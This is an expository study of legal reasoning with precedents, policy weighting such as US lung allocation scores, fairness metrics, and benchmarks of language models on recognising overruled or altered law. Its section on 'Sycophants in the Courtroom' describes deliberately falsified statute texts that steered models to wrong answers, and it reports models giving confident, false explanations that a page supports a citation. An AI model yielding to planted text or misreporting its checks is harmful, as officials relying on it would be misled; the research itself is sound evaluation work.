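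One response is to treat the missing leash as a new factor in the airline's favour, so that the later court is simply distinguishing the precedent. Mullins accepts that this works in the example but doubts that it works in general. If the record does not mention a leash, that does not prove there was none. The absence of a factor that favours one side also does not always help the other. For example, bribing an employee to get a trade secret counts against a defendant, but the absence of a bribe does not count in the defendant's favour.

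Mullins instead classifies the practice as a limited form of overruling. Ordinary overruling removes a precedent entirely, whereas a narrowed precedent keeps its facts and outcome and still binds in any case that is at least as strong for the side that originally won. Narrowing cannot create a contradiction in a consistent case base. But it takes away some of the earlier court's authority, so a later court needs the power to do it, and a program would need information about which courts have that power.

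The objection does not help with the late benefit claim, because each winner had only one factor. A court has nothing to add to either reason, so the conflict remains however narrowly it reads the judgments. In Canavotto's tax example the objection does help, since a court could say that Mrs B won because of her job and her bank account together. That reading no longer contradicts the ruling that Mr A's job alone was not enough, and Mr C would still lose under it.

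A court has more freedom if it can redescribe the facts as well. Suppose it notices that the misleading letter in Case 1 came from a senior official, and treats this as a further factor for the claimant. The new claimant's letter came from a junior clerk, so her claim is no longer at least as strong as the one in Case 1. Under the result model, only Case 2 then applies, and she loses. A program can calculate this result once somebody has entered the new factor, but the calculation does not show whether the official's seniority should have mattered.

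## How a system trades one policy goal against another

The models of precedent described so far record which factors won and which lost, but not why a factor should count. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed adding the reasons. They argued that case law serves social purposes, and that a judge who faces two conflicting rules has to choose between the purposes behind them. A program can then treat each judgment as evidence of how courts rank those purposes, and apply the ranking to new cases.

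### Explaining precedents by the values behind them

Berman and Hafner used three old cases in which one person was pursuing wild animals and another interfered. In *Pierson v Post* (1805), a man was hunting a fox with hounds on open land when another man killed it and carried it off. The hunter lost because he had never possessed the fox. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, a man who made his living by luring ducks to his own pond won against a neighbour who had maliciously frightened them away with guns. In *Young v Hitchens*, one commercial fisherman was closing his net when a competing commercial fisherman sped into the gap and took the fish. The competitor won.

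Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, turned the idea into a formal model. They link each factor to the side it favours and to a value that a ruling for that side would promote. The pursuer's lack of possession favours the other side, because a clear rule about possession discourages lawsuits. If the pursuer was on his own land, that favours him, because a ruling for him would promote property rights. If either party was earning a living, that favours that party, because the ruling would promote productive work.

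| Case | Values behind a ruling for the pursuer | Values behind a ruling for the other side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson* | None | Fewer lawsuits | Other side |
| *Keeble* | Productive work, property | Fewer lawsuits | Pursuer |
| *Young* | Productive work | Fewer lawsuits, productive work | Other side |

*Keeble* shows that the court ranked productive work and property, taken together, above reducing the number of lawsuits. *Young* can be explained without a ranking, because the values on the rival's side include the only value on the pursuer's side.

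If the rival in *Young* had been a holidaymaker fishing for fun, the only values in conflict would have been productive work and fewer lawsuits. None of the three judgments compares those two values on their own. The fisherman wins if productive work ranks higher and loses if fewer lawsuits does, and either ranking fits all three precedents. Bench-Capon and Atkinson explain in *Precedential Constraint* (2021) that older programs such as HYPO and CATO produced arguments for each side and left the user to choose.

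The ranking of policy goals, like the choice of factors, depends on who describes the cases. The dissenting judge in *Pierson* thought that foxes were pests and that the law should encourage people to hunt them. If a modeller agrees and counts pest control as productive work, *Pierson* becomes a ruling that reducing lawsuits matters more than productive work, and the fisherman loses to the holidaymaker.

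Considering values does not remove the conflict in the late benefit claim either. Suppose "misled" stands for honest dealing by officials and "late" for protecting public money from claims that nobody can check. Honest dealing then outranks protecting public money in Case 1, and the order is reversed in Case 2. Bench-Capon and Sartor accept that a community's ranking may change over time, so a court could read the later judgment as a change of priorities. They add that once two people disagree about the ranking itself, they are arguing about politics and general morality rather than law.

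### Weighted scores

A ranking of goals shows which one matters more but not by how much, so it cannot represent the view that a large gain in a lower-ranked goal is worth a small loss in a higher-ranked one. A weighted score gives each goal a numerical weight, which allows this kind of trade-off.

Suppose a council has one public flat and two applicants. It rates each applicant from 0 to 1 on need and on waiting time.

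| Applicant | Need | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If need has weight *w* and waiting time has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) and B scores 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*). A scores higher only if *w* is above 0.625. With equal weights B wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and with a weight of 0.7 on need A wins by 0.72 to 0.66. Because A leads by 0.3 on need and B leads by 0.5 on waiting time, A wins only if a point of need is worth more than five thirds of a point of waiting time.

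The effect of a weight depends on the scale it multiplies. Suppose the council gives the full mark for ten years on the list, so that A has waited three years and B eight. If it instead gives the full mark only for twenty years, their marks fall to 0.15 and 0.4, and with equal weights A now wins by 0.525 to 0.50. The council has reversed the result without changing the weights, and the applicants' circumstances are the same. People who argue about a score tend to argue about the weights, although the choice of scale can matter as much.

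### Thresholds and strict priority

Instead of using a score, the council could set a hard threshold and consider only applicants whose need is at least 0.7, which excludes B however long B has waited. Or it could use strict priority, ranking everyone by need and using waiting time only to break ties. A would then win even if A's need were 0.61 and B's were 0.60.

Both methods are easy to explain and check, and they suit goals that the council refuses to trade. For example, a family's long wait should not override a rule against housing it in a flat that is too small. The drawback is that a tiny difference can decide who gets a flat. An applicant just below the threshold gets nothing, and under strict priority a difference of 0.01 in need outweighs twenty years of waiting.

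Weighting can give the same order as strict priority. If the council records scores for need to two decimal places, a weight of 0.991 on need has this effect, because the smallest possible difference in need then outweighs the largest possible difference in waiting time.

Until 2023, the United States used thresholds and priority groups to allocate donated lungs. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the rules sorted patients into 36 groups by age, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked them individually only within each group. Patients in one group came before those in the next, even if those in the next were sicker. For example, a patient 249 nautical miles from the donor with an identical blood type came before a much sicker patient 251 nautical miles away with a compatible but not identical blood type.

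The older lung allocation score ranked patients within each group. It combined expected survival without a transplant and expected survival after one, and gave the first twice the weight of the second. The group boundaries had no stated weights. Analysts estimated the weighted score that would most closely match the whole system for adult donors. Distance accounted for 81% of that score and medical priority for 10%.

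### Setting the weights for donated lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, replaced the groups in March 2023 with a single composite score out of 100. Federal law and regulations supplied the goals, including ranking patients by medical urgency, avoiding futile transplants, promoting access and placing organs efficiently. OPTN's lung committee proposed the weights.

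| Goal | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival while waiting (urgency) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that make a match hard | 15 | 14.17 |
| Access for children and for past living donors | 25 | 23.61 |
| Efficient placement (distance) | 10 | 15 |

The committee began with the estimate of the old system's implied weights. It then ran a public exercise in which 196 people, including patients and transplant professionals, compared the goals in pairs. They mostly favoured children, survival before and after transplant, and patients who are hard to match. They ranked efficiency and past donors lower, except for those from the organisations that recover organs.

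Participants on average favoured a weight of around 12% for past living donors, but the committee gave them 5%, because they very rarely need a lung and the extra points would have had to come from another goal. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used machine learning on simulation data to estimate how much a change that served one goal would set back another. They found, for example, that raising the weight given to children above 30% brought them no further benefit.

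Simulations of complete policies then compared possible weights. Four of the results show what the committee was choosing between.

| Simulated policy | Deaths on the waiting list | Deaths within two years of transplant | Median distance, nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old groups | 435 | 23.38% | 195 |
| Equal survival weights, 10% on efficiency | 260 | 23.44% | 353 |
| Equal survival weights, 20% on efficiency | 280 | 24.08% | 236 |
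| Double weight on urgency, 10% on efficiency | 231 | 23.71% | 345 |

The committee chose the second policy, although the fourth was predicted to result in 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list. It reasoned that equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. Some people objected during public comment that survival after transplant is harder to predict and should count for less, but the committee kept the equal weights.

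The committee also had to choose how to convert each prediction into points. For survival after transplant, every expected day is worth the same number of points. For urgency, points rise steeply as time runs out. The committee reasoned that when a day passes, a patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chance at a transplant, while one who can wait a hundred days loses only a hundredth. Under the published formula, a patient predicted to live for half of the next year without a transplant gets about 4 of the 25 points, while one predicted to live ten days gets nearly 23.

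Anyone can use these formulas to work out what a weight means in practice. The committee asked how much more urgent an adult's case must be to outrank a child's. A teenager receives 20 points for being under 18. If the model predicts that the teenager will survive the full year without a transplant, an otherwise identical adult ranks higher only if predicted to survive fewer than about 24 days without one.

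If a patient's doctors think the score misrepresents the case, they can ask a review board for an exception on any goal except efficiency.

The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early results from national and multicentre studies showed more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But transplants for patients with blood type O fell unexpectedly soon after the change, according to Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution and commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. He attributed the fall to the loss of the old priority for identical blood types, whose effect the simulations had underestimated. OPTN corrected the points for blood type in September 2023.

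### The 2025 revision

By October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN had documented a rise in organs going to patients out of turn since the composite score began. The score had spread the top-ranked patients across more hospitals and over longer distances. The Board hoped organisations would keep to the ranking if the logistics were simpler. On 20 November 2025 it voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the new formulas.

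According to its minutes (OPTN, 2025), the medical committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score at that time, partly because the number of organs going out of turn was already falling. Its members then voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, for the 15% option if the Board decided it had to act. Limited modelling had linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* describes the committee as unanimously opposed, which fairly summarises its view on whether to act but leaves out the conditional vote.

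The Board cut all the other weights by the same proportion, so the trade-offs among them did not change. The adult in the earlier comparison still needs fewer than about 24 days to overtake the teenager. Only the trade-off between distance and the other factors changed, and over long distances most of that change came from a new distance scale. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away. Raising only the distance weight would have widened the gap to about 1.9 points. With the new scale as well, the gap is 9 points.

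Suppose the nearer patient would survive the next year without a transplant. The more distant patient used to rank higher if expected to survive no more than about 275 of the next 365 days. Now that patient's need must be more urgent, with an expected survival of no more than about 102 days. An announcement that efficiency has gone "from 10% to 15%" gives little idea of how large that change is.

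The public comments show that the same five points could be taken from the other weights in many ways. Two directors of a Florida transplant programme, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, argued that the new weights would hurt older patients with fibrotic lung disease, who may need lungs from far away, and that hospitals could already decline distant organs. Sinha wanted the Board to reverse the change or, if it insisted on 15%, to take the points only from the children's 20. He thought that 15 points would still give a child an insurmountable lead. That is not quite right under the formulas, because an adult with fewer than about 55 days to live would, other things being equal, overtake a teenager who was in no danger.

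The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the Board makes it permanent or replaces it. OPTN publishes its weights, formulas and votes, so outsiders can check these claims. In many systems, programmers set such weights without anyone noticing that doing so makes policy.

### Fairness measures that conflict by arithmetic

More donated lungs would ease the conflict between distance and urgency. Other goals conflict for purely mathematical reasons, and the best-known example comes from risk scores in criminal justice.

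In 2016 *Machine Bias*, an article by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, used records from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Among people with no new recorded offence within two years, the score had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. These figures were correct, and so were those in the reply from Northpointe, as the maker of COMPAS was then called. The company said a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten of the people who received it in each group went on to reoffend.

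Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs in a group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
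- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

They always satisfy one equation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose a score has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score also flags about 233 of the 500 non-reoffenders, or about 47%. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 people reoffend and the score flags 210 of them. It also flags 140 of the 700 non-reoffenders, or 20%.

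A designer who wants the false positive rate to be 20% in both groups has to give up something else. If the score still catches 70% of reoffenders in the first group, 78% of its flags there will be correct, so a flag is more likely to be correct in that group than in the other. If flags stay correct 60% of the time, the score can catch only 30% of reoffenders in the first group. The conflict disappears when the base rates are equal or when the score makes no mistakes.

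Better data may narrow the gap, and the base rate itself may be unreliable because it counts only recorded offences. If the police watch one group more closely, part of the difference between the groups reflects policing. But as long as the recorded rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, no choice of weights will equalise all three measures. The same equation applies to a benefits agency that flags claims for fraud checks. Its officials can decide whether it matters more that innocent claimants in every group face the same risk of a check, or that a flag indicates the same likelihood of fraud in every group.

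### Whether all values fit on one scale

Some philosophers have a more basic objection to weighted scores. They hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), offered a test for cases where neither of two options seems better. If the options are equally good, a slight improvement to one should make it the better choice, but often it does not. For example, a council may be unable to say whether A or B has the better claim to the flat, and learning that B has waited another month may not help. In that case, the two claims were not equal, even though neither was better.

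A score cannot represent that situation, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. The lung score is calculated to four decimal places, and a patient who is ahead by a ten-thousandth of a point gets the organ, whether or not anyone thinks the difference matters. Judges have made similar complaints about weighing. In 1988 Justice Antonin Scalia compared a US test that weighed a state's interests against the burden on trade between states to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

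The usual reply is that somebody has to get the flat or the lung, and that every decision implies a trade-off even if nobody writes it down. A council that prefers A to B acts as if need had a weight above 0.625. The old lung rules are good evidence for this, because they stated no weight for distance against urgency, and distance turned out to dominate. Writing the weights down let people see this and object.

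But the reply proves less than it seems to, because a single choice is consistent with many weights, and a series of choices may be consistent with none. If the council chooses applicant A over applicant B in March, then chooses someone exactly like B over someone exactly like A in April, no single weight explains both choices. The 81% figure only approximates the old lung rules. Under those rules, no degree of urgency could move a patient into an earlier distance group, whereas under a true weighted score enough urgency could. A weight implied by a decision also doesn't necessarily measure anything. The lung committee chose to make urgency worth 25 points after consulting people who disagreed, so it is natural to ask who had the authority to choose.

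The council could account for this objection and still use scores by agreeing on a range of weights its members consider reasonable, instead of a single weight. If the range for need is 0.65 to 0.8, A wins at every weight in it, and the program can safely rank A first. If the range is 0.5 to 0.7, the winner depends on which weight they pick, and the program should report that the score does not settle the case.

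## Whether language models can tell which authority is in force

The methods described so far for ranking judgments and weighing goals all start from a list of authorities that somebody has already checked. Di Florio and colleagues' procedure, for example, removes overruled precedents in its third step, but a person has to enter which precedents those are. A language model that reads the judgments itself has to work out which have been overruled, and it can make a mistake before it chooses between authorities.

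Suppose that, in the late benefit claim example, a higher court overruled Case 2 last year. Only Case 1 is left, so the claimant wins. A model that misses the overruling will treat the two cases as conflicting, apply a tie-break and perhaps refuse the claim. Suppose instead that Case 2 still stands and a later court merely distinguished Case 1. A model that treats this as an overruling will drop Case 1 and refuse the claim. This mistake is harder to notice because the model's answer will not show that there was a conflict to settle.

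### Recognising an overruling

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In every pair, a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier case. The researchers gave each model the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and set three tasks:

- Name the case or cases that the decision overruled.
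- Confirm that the later case overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always "true".
- Say whether the earlier case overruled the later one. The right answer was always "false".

In the last two tasks the model could also answer "unknown".

| Model | Named the overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
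| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

Scores in the last column mean little, because those questions can be answered by comparing dates. A 1987 case, for example, cannot overrule a 1991 one. Qwen3 got nearly all of those questions right but confirmed almost none of the real overrulings.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in different ways when asked to confirm an overruling. GPT-5 wrongly denied 55 overrulings and answered "unknown" only three times, while Gemini denied five and answered "unknown" 131 times. Gemini had named the right case in 173 pairs when asked an open question, but it confirmed the overruling in only 100, so it failed to confirm its own correct answer in at least 73 pairs. Its score therefore depends heavily on how the user words the question, as well as on how well it reads the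 opinion.

Models made three kinds of error when naming overruled cases. Sometimes the answer was incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, and one response gave only *South Carolina v. Gathers*. A system that made this mistake would still treat the other, *Booth v. Maryland*, as good law and find a conflict between it and *Payne*. Sometimes a model named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. And sometimes it named a case that did not appear in the opinion, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

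Models were less accurate at naming the overruled case when the decision was older. GPT-5 scored 82% on overrulings since 1954, 54% on those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% on earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues blame archaic language and training data that consists mostly of modern law. But Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 75% to 65%, so a model can overcome the old language, and the earliest group has only 17 pairs. Lawyers also write more about recent overrulings, so a model may recall some of them without understanding the opinion.

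The experiment was in some ways easier than legal research. The researchers gave the model the overruling decision, whereas a lawyer usually starts with the older judgment, which does not show how later courts treated it. Every overruling was also explicit. Because every pair was a real overruling, the scores do not show how often a model would report one that never happened. The models tested date from mid-2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4 and the GPT-6 family, and Google has released Gemini 3.1 Pro, any of which might do considerably better.

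### Telling criticism from overruling

Courts more often distinguish a precedent, criticise it or decline to extend it than overrule it. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models can tell these treatments apart. It used 239 examples of a later case treating an earlier one, which Paul Hellyer had labelled for a 2018 study of commercial research services. There were two versions of the labels, a detailed one with 16 categories and a broad one with five.

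Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the broad version, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the detailed one, at 67.7%. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65% on the broad version. That answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 examples.

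Gemini 2.5 Flash made both mistakes that matter in the late benefit claim. It missed nine of the 30 examples in which the later case overruled or reversed the precedent, or recognised that another court had done so. It also reported about 34 times that a later case had noted a conflict between authorities, but Hellyer's labels support only 12 of those reports.

The model made some errors by misidentifying what a court was discussing. In one case, it answered that a court had narrowed the precedent *Kail v. Heckler*, when the court had only rejected a claimant's exaggerated reading of it. Other errors are debatable. When a court called a rule inequitable and refused to follow it, the model answered "criticised" and the label was "not followed", though a lawyer could defend either. Hellyer accepted more than one label for 46 of the examples, so nobody should expect a perfect score.

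Demir and Canbaz write in one place that the model saw only the paragraphs discussing the precedent, and in another that it saw the whole opinion. The difference matters because finding the right paragraph is a large part of the task.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, included newer models in a small test of a related skill. Verma took paragraphs that correctly cited a case and replaced that case with one that the original had distinguished or criticised. The models had to notice that the substitute did not support the paragraph. Verma also included valid citations to check whether the models wrongly rejected them.

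| Model | Rejected a distinguished substitute | Rejected a criticised substitute | Wrongly rejected valid citations, in the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 97.1% | 81.1% | 11.1% and 11.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 81.1% | 0% and 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 67.6% | 3.7% and 0% |

No set had more than 37 citations, so a difference of a few percentage points amounts to one or two cases. Still, all three models accepted some authorities that the original source had criticised. Verma did not test overruled cases.

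### How EU acts change one another

Statutes and regulations raise the same problem in a different form. One act may repeal another only in part, extend its life by a year or correct a single number in it. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, built a test called LEGAL-LINK-EU from pairs of acts in EUR-Lex, the official database of European Union law. It has 1,127 multiple-choice questions, divided equally among seven relations. One act may:

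- repeal another;
- repeal it implicitly;
- make it obsolete;
- extend its validity;
- extend its application;
- complete it; or
- correct it.

One question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, when a new regulation had just replaced an older one. The new regulation governed saithe, while herring stayed under a different, earlier regulation. A model that relies only on the fact that "the 1983 rules were repealed" answers incorrectly.

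The researchers asked the questions in three ways: without the texts of the acts, with the true texts, and with altered texts. Guessing would get 25% of the answers right.

| Model | No texts | True texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
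| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Given the correct texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash made very few mistakes, even on implicit repeals, where it scored 98.8%. This suggests that the main difficulty with legislation is getting the right texts to the model, at least when there are only two, with an average combined length of about 2,300 words.

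However, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, and in the published audit, three stronger models checked a sample of 100. Some of the official answers may be wrong, and questions written by one model may be easier for similar models.

### False text that looks official

For the altered texts, a model rewrote each pair of acts to make a wrong answer look right without stating it. It changed when rules took effect, the scope of an exception or the hierarchy between provisions, or it added misleading background. In the fishing question, the model added the word "UNIFORM" to the new regulation's title, inserted a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages completed after publication, and moved the passages on herring somewhere less obvious. These changes made the regulation appear to cover both species.

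Six of the seven models scored lower than they would have by guessing, which means that the altered texts led them to particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them. Altering a fifth of the text was enough to lower GPT-OSS 20B's score to 35.7%, and altering all of it lowered the score to 14.8%.

Molfetta and colleagues interpret this as over-trust in material that looks authoritative. A sceptic could reply that the models relied on the text they were given. A careful lawyer who saw only the altered fishing regulation would probably also conclude that it covered herring. The prompt included a warning that details might be misleading, but a reader who has never seen the original cannot tell which ones are.

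The scores without texts weaken this objection. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.5% of the questions right from memory and only 14% right with the altered texts. So on at least 56% of the questions, the false text led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but luck cannot explain a drop that large.

Two of the researchers' broader conclusions are less secure. They argue that larger models are more easily misled, because Llama-3.1 8B resisted the altered texts best. But Llama also made the least use of the true texts, and a model that reads poorly is less affected by any text, true or altered. They also argue, from a parallel test in medicine, that the weakness is worse in law. This is clearly true of the two GPT-OSS models, which stayed above 50% on altered medical texts. But Gemini fell to 18.8% in medicine, and the four smallest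 models did worse there than in law.

All seven models were small or dated by 2026, and the researchers ran the GPT-OSS models and Gemini at low reasoning settings. The study used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only to audit the questions. It is still unclear whether a model that reasons for longer would check a suspicious clause or just build a better argument for it.

In an ordinary office, the false text can appear without an adversary, because an out-of-date copy of a regulation also looks official and has the wrong dates.

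### When the right authority is missing

A search may also fail to find the governing authority. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests what models do when this happens, using questions from the CaseHOLD dataset. Each question is based on a passage from a US court opinion that cites a case and states its holding in brackets. The bracketed statement is removed and offered as one of five options, along with four similar statements about other cases.

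Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the true holding with one from another case, making "none" the correct answer. He compared six language models with four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The table shows the language models and Jev, the most cautious of the decision models.

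| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, these are mostly recent models, but they are small and were run at the lowest reasoning setting. Demir attributes the pattern to training and grading that reward answering over admitting doubt. Asking a model how sure it is may not help much, since in a pilot GPT-6 Luna reported an average confidence of 91% in its wrong choices.

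A cross-check worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if the decision model pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions. But the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Stronger models make a similar mistake when the case is right but the supporting passage is missing. In his main experiment, Verma changed only the page number in a citation and gave the model the text of the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning missed 40% of these errors in court opinions and 18% in lawyers' briefs. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 63% and 46%, though it rarely rejected a valid citation.

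The explanations were often false too. For about two-thirds of the errors they missed, the models claimed that the page expressly or directly supported the point. Such an explanation is worse than none for an official who relies on it instead of opening the judgment. Telling the models to check the page itself helped them catch more errors, but they also rejected more valid citations.

Demir's missing holdings represent only one kind of absence. He notes that an authority can also be missing because a court has overruled it or because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, but he tested neither. The tendency to settle for the nearest available case would matter in the same way there. If a search returned only Case 2, a model with this tendency would apply it.

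### How far a citator would help

Lawyers normally use a citator, rather than their own reading, to check whether a case is still good law. A citator is a database of how later cases have treated each judgment. The main American ones are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. Their editors read new decisions, label how each one treats the cases it cites, and attach coloured flags to warn that a case may no longer be good law.

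For explicit overrulings, checking a citator works far better than asking a model. The citator leads from the old case to the new one, which is the step that Zhang and colleagues' experiment left out, and a program can read its label without interpreting 17,000 words. A system that consulted a citator would avoid many of the false conflicts that arise from authorities no longer in force.

Citators make mistakes too. Demir and Canbaz report that comparisons of citators in 2000 and 2018 found that they missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. Ten examples in their own dataset are cases that a citator flagged as negative but Hellyer judged neutral. A model that relies on official-looking text would probably repeat such an error confidently.

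The best citators also cost money. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave GPT-5 tools for searching legal databases and asked it to find false or misdescribed citations in 1,300 excerpts. It caught 84.4% of those citations, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It sometimes failed because its tools could not reach the necessary records, and Liu and colleagues note that people without subscriptions face the same barrier. Demir and Canbaz also faced it when they searched CourtListener, a free database, for 329 later decisions and found the full text of only 239.

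Even a complete and accurate citator would leave some legal judgments to be made. A single flag on the older fishing rules would be misleading, because their status depended on the type of fish. A flag also doesn't settle whether a precedent still binds a particular court. The US circuits disagree about when a panel may stop following a precedent that the Supreme Court has only weakened, so the same citator entry would call for different answers in different circuits.

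Citators are weakest at finding real conflicts that no court has noticed, because they record how later cases treat the judgments those cases cite. In *Farmer v. FilmTec*, the 2024 panel contradicted the 1999 decision without mentioning it, so a citator built on citations would have had no link between the two to label. Somebody had to find both decisions and read them together to see the conflict.

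## What language models do when they are asked to judge

A model that has correctly identified the authorities in force still has to decide the case. Researchers have tested language models as judges in several ways, and some reused cases from earlier experiments with real judges, which allows a direct comparison of models and judges. In most of these tests, existing law supplies an answer, so they measure how closely a model follows a rule. Only a few resemble the late benefit claim, where an official faces two judgments of equal rank that require opposite results.

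### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to consider a lightly altered appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, with invented briefs about one simple issue of law. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case. A precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and legally irrelevant details made the defendant either sympathetic or unsympathetic.

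The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that when 91 elite US law students decided the same case, their decisions depended on the precedent and not on sympathy.

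Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Like the students, it responded strongly to the precedent and not to sympathy. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means deciding by the legal rule alone. They tried to make the model behave more like the judges and failed. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, describes two of the attempts. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

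Because the four versions differed only in the precedent and the portrayal, any difference in outcomes must come from one of these or from chance. The method can therefore detect influences that judges do not admit to and may not notice. But chance is a serious possibility with so few judges. Posner and Saran report 31, so only about 15 saw each version of the precedent. The two groups would have had to differ by about 35 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so a precedent that changed the mind of one judge in five could easily have gone undetected. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight was not clearly wrong.

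The experiment set law against sympathy. Nobody, human or machine, had to choose between two precedents.

### Choosing between two states' laws

Posner and Saran's second comparison is closer to a conflict of authorities. It reuses an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a friend had offered the injured passenger a ride. The judges had to imagine that they sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim.

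Courts answer such questions with choice-of-law doctrines, which work much like the ranking rules described earlier. Wyoming courts have traditionally applied the law of the place where the accident happened, which lawyers call a rule because one fact decides the matter. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which is a standard because the judge has to weigh several connections. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were, which made eight versions.

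In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges had reached it 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did.

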